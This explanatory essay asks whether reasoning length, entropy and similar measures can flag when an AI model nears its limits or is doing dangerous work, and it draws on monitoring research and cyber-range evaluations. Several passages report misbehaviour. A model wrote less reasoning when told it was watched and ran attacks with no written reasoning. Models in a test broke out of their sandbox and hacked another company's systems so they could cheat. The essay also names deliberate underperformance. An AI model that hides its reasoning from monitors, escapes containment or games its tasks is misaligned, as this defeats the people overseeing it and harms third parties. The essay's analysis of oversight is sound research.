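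Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

The trend probably follows from general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what improves a model's ability to reason without written steps. Some changes to model architecture helped, as did lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, in the base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. OpenAI's researchers caution that the ability to reason without written steps is an imperfect guide to how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

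The Russian business magazine Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. On such a task, an alarm triggered by long reasoning would flag only the weaker model, which undermines the use of length as a sign of capability.

Models can also shorten their written reasoning in response to monitoring. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, in Financial Express, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told it was being observed, and that some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

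### Setting a threshold

A model's effort setting can change how long it reasons about the same problem. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip for language models, reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its output from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens per answer on problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. If an operator flagged every reply with more than 10,000 reasoning tokens, the same problem would typically be flagged only at the higher setting.

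The effect of the effort setting varies between models. In Hu and Wang's tests, the two GPT-OSS models wrote about the same amount for arithmetic at low, medium and high effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting caps length, and that training determines how much a model writes for each problem. But for GPT-5.5, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning rose from 76.7% to 85.5% of the cost of answering science questions between the two settings it compared. If the questions and final answers cost the same at both settings, the model wrote about 80% more reasoning.

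An operator could allow for this by comparing each reply with the usual length for the same model, setting and type of task. An alarm for unusually long replies would still flag answers to harmless problems that are harder than usual, answers to easy but unfamiliar problems, and failed attempts in which the model kept repeating the same steps. It would also miss an attack that a model carries out with little or no written reasoning.

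In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI therefore considers monitoring still useful when harmful behavior requires long reasoning. This is a reason to read long reasoning closely, and a token count could help an operator choose which replies to read first, but it doesn't measure whether their content is harmful.

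## Do these measures show where a model's ability ends?

In experiments on puzzles, reasoning got shorter in some models and longer in others once the puzzles passed the model's capability limit (the difficulty beyond which it mostly fails). An operator therefore can't reliably find that limit from reasoning length without checking answers. Measures of confidence do better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they miss errors that a model makes consistently, and further training changes their values.

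### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

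Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each level and checked every move with a simulator. They also tested versions of the same models without long reasoning. On easy puzzles, these versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-difficulty puzzles. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero.

The models reasoned at greater length as problems got harder, until accuracy was close to collapsing. Their reasoning then got shorter, although most models were well below their maximum output length. Reasoning length fell most steeply in OpenAI's o3-mini and less steeply in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models were given the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle, accuracy still collapsed at about the same level of difficulty.

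The number of moves in a solution did not predict where a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. That would fit the maze experiment, in which reasoning length stopped tracking difficulty on unfamiliar mazes.

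### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the experiment's design caused most of the failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the Apple team tested such cases and scored them as failures. Lawsen is right that those results don't measure the models' ability, but this objection doesn't explain the failure on the 11-move puzzle, which has only three pairs and can be solved.

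Lawsen's other main objection was that Tower of Hanoi solutions get too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, but the Apple team allowed only 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and this program is a standard textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

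Lawsen also concedes that most models collapsed before 9 disks, well before the limit, since the list for 8 disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen argues that the models stopped early because they predicted the answer would be too long to write out, and in one replication a model's output included that reason.

Later experiments suggest that output length is only part of the explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated answers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models wrote out complete Tower of Hanoi solutions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks.

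The same team got a very different result on River Crossing after leaving out the impossible cases. Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves solve the puzzle. These small puzzles also took the most tokens, so a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty.

A sharp drop in accuracy doesn't require a sudden change in how the model works, either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention build up over a long task until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable values, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions it simplifies to

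accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001 (an invented value), accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the length, so a model could go from near-perfect to near-zero with three more disks while its noise rate stayed the same.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of repetitive task with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, but fitted less closely in some cases and failed completely in one. It accounts for falling accuracy, but not for the shorter reasoning that the Apple team saw.

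If accumulated errors cause the limit, better error control should raise it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that an error rate of even one in 1,000 steps makes failure inevitable on a task with many thousands of steps. The paper focused on eliminating errors at individual steps and reports completing without a mistake a task as long as Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. A limit measured on a single long answer may therefore be far below what the same kind of model can do as part of a larger system.

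### Longer reasoning past the limit

In tests from 2026, accuracy still drops sharply, but in several of them the models' reasoning does not get shorter. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that varied by puzzle, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The token budget was the same at every complexity level, so some failures on the longest puzzles may have come from running out of tokens.

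Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) created much larger versions of Apple's fourth puzzle, stacking blocks, for the Google DeepMind study *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan for some puzzles with more than 100 blocks to retrieve and stack. In successful attempts, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. The model didn't cut its reasoning short as it approached its limit, and its failures clustered among the longest attempts.

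In this case, long reasoning was at least a rough sign that the model was close to failing. But an alarm set at 10,000 tokens would go off on nearly every plan longer than about 210 steps, including plans the model got right.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), at ETH Zurich, tested four models on 21 other logic puzzles, such as placing tents on a grid. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer at the three difficulty levels they describe as easy, normal and hard for people.

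| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.5%, 10,180 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
| Qwen3 235B | 44.8%, 19,033 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0.0%, 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3%, 20,633 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0.0%, 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 56.2%, 29,714 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |

All four models wrote more on the hard puzzles than on the normal ones, even though they solved almost none of the hard ones. The increase varied a lot. Kimi K2 wrote 40% more, whereas Qwen3 wrote only 2% more as its accuracy fell from 21% to zero.

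If an operator set a single alarm threshold of 20,000 tokens for all four models, then based on the averages, it would flag Kimi K2 on easy puzzles, most of which it solves, and miss GPT-5 on hard puzzles, where it fails 94% of the time.

A separate threshold for each model would help only if length keeps rising with difficulty. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens on a 4-disk puzzle, 15,000 on a 7-disk one and 5,000 again on a 10-disk one, which it always fails (invented figures that follow the pattern the Apple team found). A threshold of 10,000 flags the 7-disk puzzle, which the model may well solve, and misses the 10-disk one. Flagging short answers instead would catch the 10-disk puzzle, but also the trivial 4-disk one. To tell those two apart, the operator would already need to know how hard the puzzle is, which the alarm was supposed to detect.

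The pattern can differ even for one model on one puzzle. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, its tokens per request rose with difficulty, then fell once the puzzle became too hard for it to solve. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together in a dialogue, token use stayed high even when they failed. In most trials, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching a solution.

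### The deep-thinking ratio

Because length is a poor guide, Chen and colleagues propose measuring how much processing each token needs inside the model. Their measure, the deep-thinking ratio, uses the logit lens, which reads a provisional prediction from each layer.

1. For each token of the answer, they use the lens to get a next-token distribution at every layer.
2. They compare each layer's distribution with the final one, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies, so it is zero when they are identical.
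3. They treat the prediction as settled at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less.
4. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the model, they call the token a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.
5. The ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in the whole answer.

Suppose the final layer gives the next token "13" a probability of 100%. A middle layer that gives "13" 10% and "12" 90% diverges from the final layer by 0.76 bits, so the prediction hasn't settled. The prediction counts as settled at the next layer even if that layer gives each number 50%, because the divergence has dropped to 0.31 bits. In one answer that Chen and colleagues examined, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late.

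A high ratio is meant to indicate productive effort, so a model near its limit should have a low one. On one geometry problem from the AIME competition, a correct answer from GPT-OSS-120B had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. An incorrect answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and it ended in a guess.

The wrong answer contained more deep-thinking tokens than the right one, about 3,850 compared with about 710, but its ratio was lower because it had so many other tokens. The ratio therefore partly measures length, and some of its success may come from the tendency of wrong answers to be long.

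Effort settings cause a similar problem. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high lowered the ratio but improved accuracy. Chen and colleagues think the extra reasoning may spread the work over more tokens, and they caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings. An operator who took a low ratio as a sign that the model was near its limit would judge the more accurate setting to be closer to that limit.

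### Correlations with accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared the ratio with other measures on four benchmarks, three of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. They used eight model variants, which gave 32 combinations of variant and benchmark. Six of the variants came from running two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings each. Each variant answered every question 25 times.

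For each combination, they sorted the answers by a measure, divided them into five equal groups and correlated the measure with the groups' average accuracy. The table reverses the sign of entropy and perplexity, so higher values mean more confidence. Self-certainty also measures confidence, by how far the model's predictions are from giving every token an equal chance.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Combinations with the opposite sign |
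|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.59 | 3 of 32 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.22 | 10 of 32 |
| Negative entropy | 0.57 | 4 of 32 |
| Self-certainty | 0.61 | 3 of 32 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 | 2 of 32 |

The ratio has the highest average and the fewest reversals. Entropy does nearly as well and is much easier to compute, because it needs only the model's final output.

The reversals matter to anyone setting a threshold because they can occur within a single model. On problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, the correlation between length and accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B was +0.87 at low effort, −0.79 at medium and −0.97 at high. Longer answers were thus more likely to be right at low effort but less likely at medium and high. The relationship between entropy and accuracy reversed between models on the same problems. Confident answers were more often right for a DeepSeek model (0.86)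 but more often wrong for Qwen3-30B (−0.80).

Even a high correlation between group averages is weak evidence about any single answer, because averaging hides the variation within each group. Suppose five groups have average accuracies of 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%, and their average scores rise in equal steps. The correlation is then 1.0, but using an answer's group to predict whether it is right gives an AUROC of only about 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

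The groups also seem to mix answers to easy and hard questions. If hard questions tend to produce long, uncertain and wrong answers, all of these measures will correlate with accuracy, even if none distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They generated 48 answers per question, kept the half with the highest ratios over the first 50 tokens, and took the most common final answer. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this got 94.7% of the AIME 2025 problems right, compared with 92.7% when all 48 answers voted. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. The gains on the other three benchmarks were smaller, and there was no gain on HMMT. The main benefit was that the method used about half as many tokens.

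### Semantic entropy

The entropy measures discussed so far respond to uncertainty about wording as well as facts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a measure that removes much of the effect of wording in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed and tested it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method is to ask a model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can check.

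Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Treating each wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

If all ten answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, however much the wording varied.

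Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. That is a real improvement, but semantic entropy would still rank about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order.

If all ten answers had meant Sydney, the semantic entropy would also have been zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they do not claim that it detects errors a model makes consistently. Some small models give every token in a wrong answer a probability close to 1, so sampling them repeatedly would mostly produce the same answer.

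Like other uncertainty scores, semantic entropy gives false alarms on questions with more than one right answer. If the question is "Name a city in Australia" and the model names ten different cities, all ten answers are correct and the semantic entropy is 3.3 bits. Much difficult work also has more than one right answer, because a program or a proof can usually be written in several ways.

Semantic entropy therefore suits short factual questions better than long work. Competition mathematics is a convenient middle case because the final answer is usually a number, which is easy to compare. For a long proof, the second model would have to determine whether two different arguments are equivalent, and the operator would have to generate ten proofs to check one.

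### What training does to a threshold

Developers often improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, and training makes the tokens in successful answers more likely. If those tokens were already the likely ones, the distribution becomes more concentrated and its entropy falls.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They found that, without measures to prevent it, entropy dropped sharply early in training, and that the model's performance R followed its entropy H closely:

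R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 (invented values), performance is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1, and 50%, its maximum, at zero. The model improves by becoming less uncertain, and it stops improving when almost no uncertainty is left.

Suppose an operator sets an alarm to fire when entropy exceeds 0.5 bits. At some step in a calculation, the original model gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the alarm fires. After training, it gives them 95% and 5%, or 0.29 bits, and the alarm does not fire. This is fine if the favored option is now correct, but on problems unlike those used in training, the model may have become more confident in a mistake. The operator would have to reset the threshold for each new version, using problems with known answers.

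Reasoning length can change just as much. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained models to leave out reasoning that contributed little to the answer. On four mathematics benchmarks, one version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model went from an average of 6,252 tokens per answer to 1,476, while its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. An alarm set at 5,000 tokens would have gone off often before this training and rarely after it, although the model's ability had hardly changed.

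Zeng and colleagues warn that raw log probabilities are unreliable for comparing answers because their scale varies. They instead compare each token only with others in the same answer, measuring the share of tokens whose log probability is above that answer's average. On two Qwen models, accuracy was 31.4% higher and token use 57% lower in the quarter of answers that scored highest on this measure than in the quarter that scored lowest.

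If training halved the surprisal of every token, this share would stay the same, so it is less sensitive to a general loss of entropy. But reinforcement learning doesn't affect all tokens equally, so the share could still shift between versions. The correction also discards information, because an answer in which every token is twice as surprising gets the same score, even if the extra uncertainty is a sign that the task is beyond the model's ability.

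### Why a failure may not mark the limit

Researchers need a known limit to check any of these measures against, and they usually find it by counting a model's failures. That count depends on how they pose the task. Some models can't solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when asked to list the moves, but solve it easily when asked for a short program.

Bohnet and colleagues rewrote their block puzzles as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking. In this form, Gemini 3 Pro began to fail occasionally at about 90 target blocks and consistently after 150. It was more reliable with the original wording. In a separate test that made the puzzles larger in every respect, the model made more errors on small graph puzzles than on small block puzzles, but it solved some graph puzzles more than twice as large as the largest block puzzles it usually solved. The underlying task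 was the same in both forms, so the results from either form alone don't show the model's limit.

A model can score low because it lacks an ability, because the prompt was poor, or because it deliberately underperformed. Its entropy or reasoning length alone is not enough to tell which.

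## Are harder tasks more dangerous?

In general, a task's difficulty is a poor guide to its danger. A model can need a great deal of computation to solve a harmless mathematics problem, and a short, easy answer can give a well-prepared attacker the one thing they lacked. In computer security, however, the tasks that worry governments most are hard, and AI models have recently become much better at them.

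A dangerous capability is also something a model does well, so the most dangerous model might work quickly and confidently, with short reasoning and low entropy. Recent hacking tests allow a partial check of this argument.

### Effort falls as ability rises

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. It has stronger defenses than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the figures for the three OpenAI models that attempted it.

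| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newest model took about a third of the time its predecessor needed, so an alarm that ranked the two by effort would rate the older one as more dangerous. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports the same trend on real software and devices. Successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than those by GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

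Still, the argument is only partly right. GPT-6.2 Astra's effort was low compared with a weaker model's, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens, thousands of times as many as a long answer to a competition mathematics problem. No known study has measured entropy in such runs, so we can only guess whether the stronger model was also more confident.

A model can also reach the limit of its abilities and show a dangerous capability in the same run. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a hacking test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models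 in training had begun cheating weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, although nobody had told them to hack anything.

The assigned task was far too hard for those models, but the hacking was well within their ability. Signs that a model is struggling might therefore sometimes come before dangerous behavior. We can't tell from one incident how often that happens, or how often a stuck model just gives a wrong answer.

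### Results by level of expertise

The best case for a link between difficulty and danger comes from hacking, where the need for skilled people has long limited what attackers can do. AISI sorts its shorter hacking tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025.

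No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the figures for the other levels.

| Level | Token budget per attempt | Success rate |
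|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 2.5 million | about 95% |
| Apprentice | 2.5 million | about 85% |
| Practitioner | 50 million | about 93% |
| Expert | 50 million | 73% |

Practitioner tasks look easier than apprentice tasks here, probably because the model had 20 times as many tokens for them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates of 48.6% to 71.4% on expert tasks in a later comparison of four models.

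These tasks test single skills, while a real attack chains many together. AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The network was small and had no active defenders.

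Zero Energy is a more demanding test, though it also had no human defenders. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them an easier start than intended. Even so, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. In cybersecurity, models that succeed at harder tasks have clearly posed more risk.

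However, nobody can reliably predict which tasks will be hard for a model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected Zero Energy to defeat every model released in 2026. Irregular sorted its 226 challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was highest on the easy challenges (63%) and lowest on the "elite" ones (0%), as predicted, but it was higher on the hard ones (39%) than on the medium ones (30%).

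The link between difficulty and danger also applies to models, not to individual requests. AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an example of these abilities arriving together, with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. A model that does well on hard harmless work probably does well on hard harmful work too, so the difficulty of a conversation doesn't show which kind of work it involves.

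### Human hours and token budgets

AISI also measures difficulty by how long a task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

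The 16 minutes are an expert's working time, not the model's, and the estimate holds only for tasks like those in AISI's collection.

The number of hours a task takes a person measures how much work it involves, not how much damage it could do. A security consultant might spend 12 hours breaking into a client's network with permission, and a criminal might spend 12 hours on the same steps without it. Both tasks could require the same reasoning.

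The time horizon also depends heavily on how many tokens the model may use, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The trend for the best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

The longest task in the collection was 12 hours long in AISI's earlier account, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. A model that looks harmless in a short test may therefore be dangerous if somebody pays for a long run.

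### Hard but harmless, easy but harmful

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

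If Claude wrote all those lines at only five tokens each, the proof took 85 million tokens, not counting reasoning. That is more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in used, so a token limit low enough to flag that break-in would also have flagged the proof. Some encryption relies on prime numbers, but the proof doesn't make that encryption easier to break, because attackers could already assume the hypothesis was true.

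Five days later a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This version was more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one. A proof's length therefore depends on how much someone has tidied it as well as on how hard the problem is.

Many attacks need no new ideas. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, NCSC head Richard Horne blames an expected rise in cyber incidents on old weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for too long. In his view, AI lets attackers find and exploit those weaknesses at far greater scale, but it has not created new ways to attack.

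ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began through four familiar routes, including phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords) and the misuse of valid accounts. A convincing phishing email is a few sentences long, and any current model can write one easily. The 88% is a share of incidents, not of damage, so it doesn't show that the most severe attacks are easy.

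### What the person asking already has

CSIS uses ladders and gates to explain the difference between difficulty and danger. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a person or group. The ladder is everything they can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, equipment and access. AI adds rungs, but some people start with more than others. A gate's height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be.

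Suppose an outcome takes ten steps, and a novice can do two while a trained team can do nine (invented numbers). A model that works for hours and supplies five steps takes the novice to seven, which is not enough. A one-line answer that supplies the team's missing step lets the team finish. Real steps are less interchangeable than this, since a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges.

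If the novice and the team type the same question, the entropy and reasoning length will be the same apart from random variation, but the danger of answering may be very different. No improvement in the measures could reveal this difference, because it depends on who is asking rather than on the computation.

A task can also be hard for people and easy for a model. In an AISI study, non-experts tried to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54% of the group with the model would have. AISI says models now write detailed protocols within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours.

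Someone who has a protocol may still be unable to carry it out. CSIS points to a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing multistage work, so it is uncertain how dangerous such a protocol would be. But if it did help someone past a real obstacle, the model might have produced it in a short, unremarkable run.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

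Governments have already adopted one rough measure of this kind for whole models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model it is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), so it would cover this one. The Biden administration's executive order on AI would not have, because it required developers to report safety test results only above 10²⁶, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recounts.

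Regulators chose training compute mostly for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that compute can be measured with established methods, that developers can estimate it before building a model, and that data center operators may be able to verify it. None of this is true of danger itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, while calling it a "very crude proxy for risk".

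*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute is a crude proxy for risk because it only imperfectly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only imperfectly indicates how much harm will follow. Better training methods weaken the first link because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Harm also depends on things compute doesn't measure, such as how many people use the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Others think the thresholds could work if combined with measures more closely tied to risk.

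In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that thresholds based on training may become less effective because developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more compute while it runs. AISI's results show that the effect can be large, since the model whose time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours had the same training compute in both cases.

*Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold regime imposes obligations based on the compute used while a model runs. Adding such an obligation would bring back the problem with long reasoning, because a limit low enough to cover the Zero Energy attacks would also cover the Riemann proof. A crude measure does less harm when it is used only to decide which developers must run more tests, rather than which users to block.

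### Thresholds based on expected harm

AI companies set their own thresholds, which measure different things. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking measures ability. One way for a model to reach it is to automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so the definition partly describes difficulty. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on results, specifically whether a model adds expected harm at severe scale. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

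They propose comparing such thresholds by calculating expected harm for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm attributable to AI is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, added up over all types of attack. A further multiplier adjusts for how widely the model is available, and equals 1 for public access through an interface. Here is the calculation for two types of attack, with invented numbers.

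| Attack | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scam, without AI | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Simple scam, with AI | 5,000,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $50 million |
| Network break-in, without AI | 10 | 1% | $50 million | $5 million |
| Network break-in, with AI | 10 | 5% | $50 million | $25 million |

AI adds $40 million of damage through the simple scam and $20 million through the difficult break-in. With other numbers, the break-in would add more damage. The formula has no separate term for difficulty, which affects the damage only by changing the number of attempts and their chance of success.

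That effect can be large. For an attack that needs several steps, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. If three steps succeed 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 8.1% of the time. Perfect help with one of the easy steps raises the attack's chance of success to 9%, while help that makes the hard step succeed 50% of the time raises it to 40.5%. This is a good reason to worry most about help with the steps that are hard for the attacker, though these may be easy for the model, as the laboratory protocols were.

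Expected harm is much closer to what regulators care about than compute is, but also much harder to measure. California and New York law count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues put worldwide damage from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their values for attack volumes and success rates as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

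### Could low complexity clear a request?

The Riemann proof shows that long, difficult reasoning isn't enough to cause severe harm, but severe harm might still require it. If it does, an operator could clear all requests that took less than some minimum amount of work and examine only the rest.

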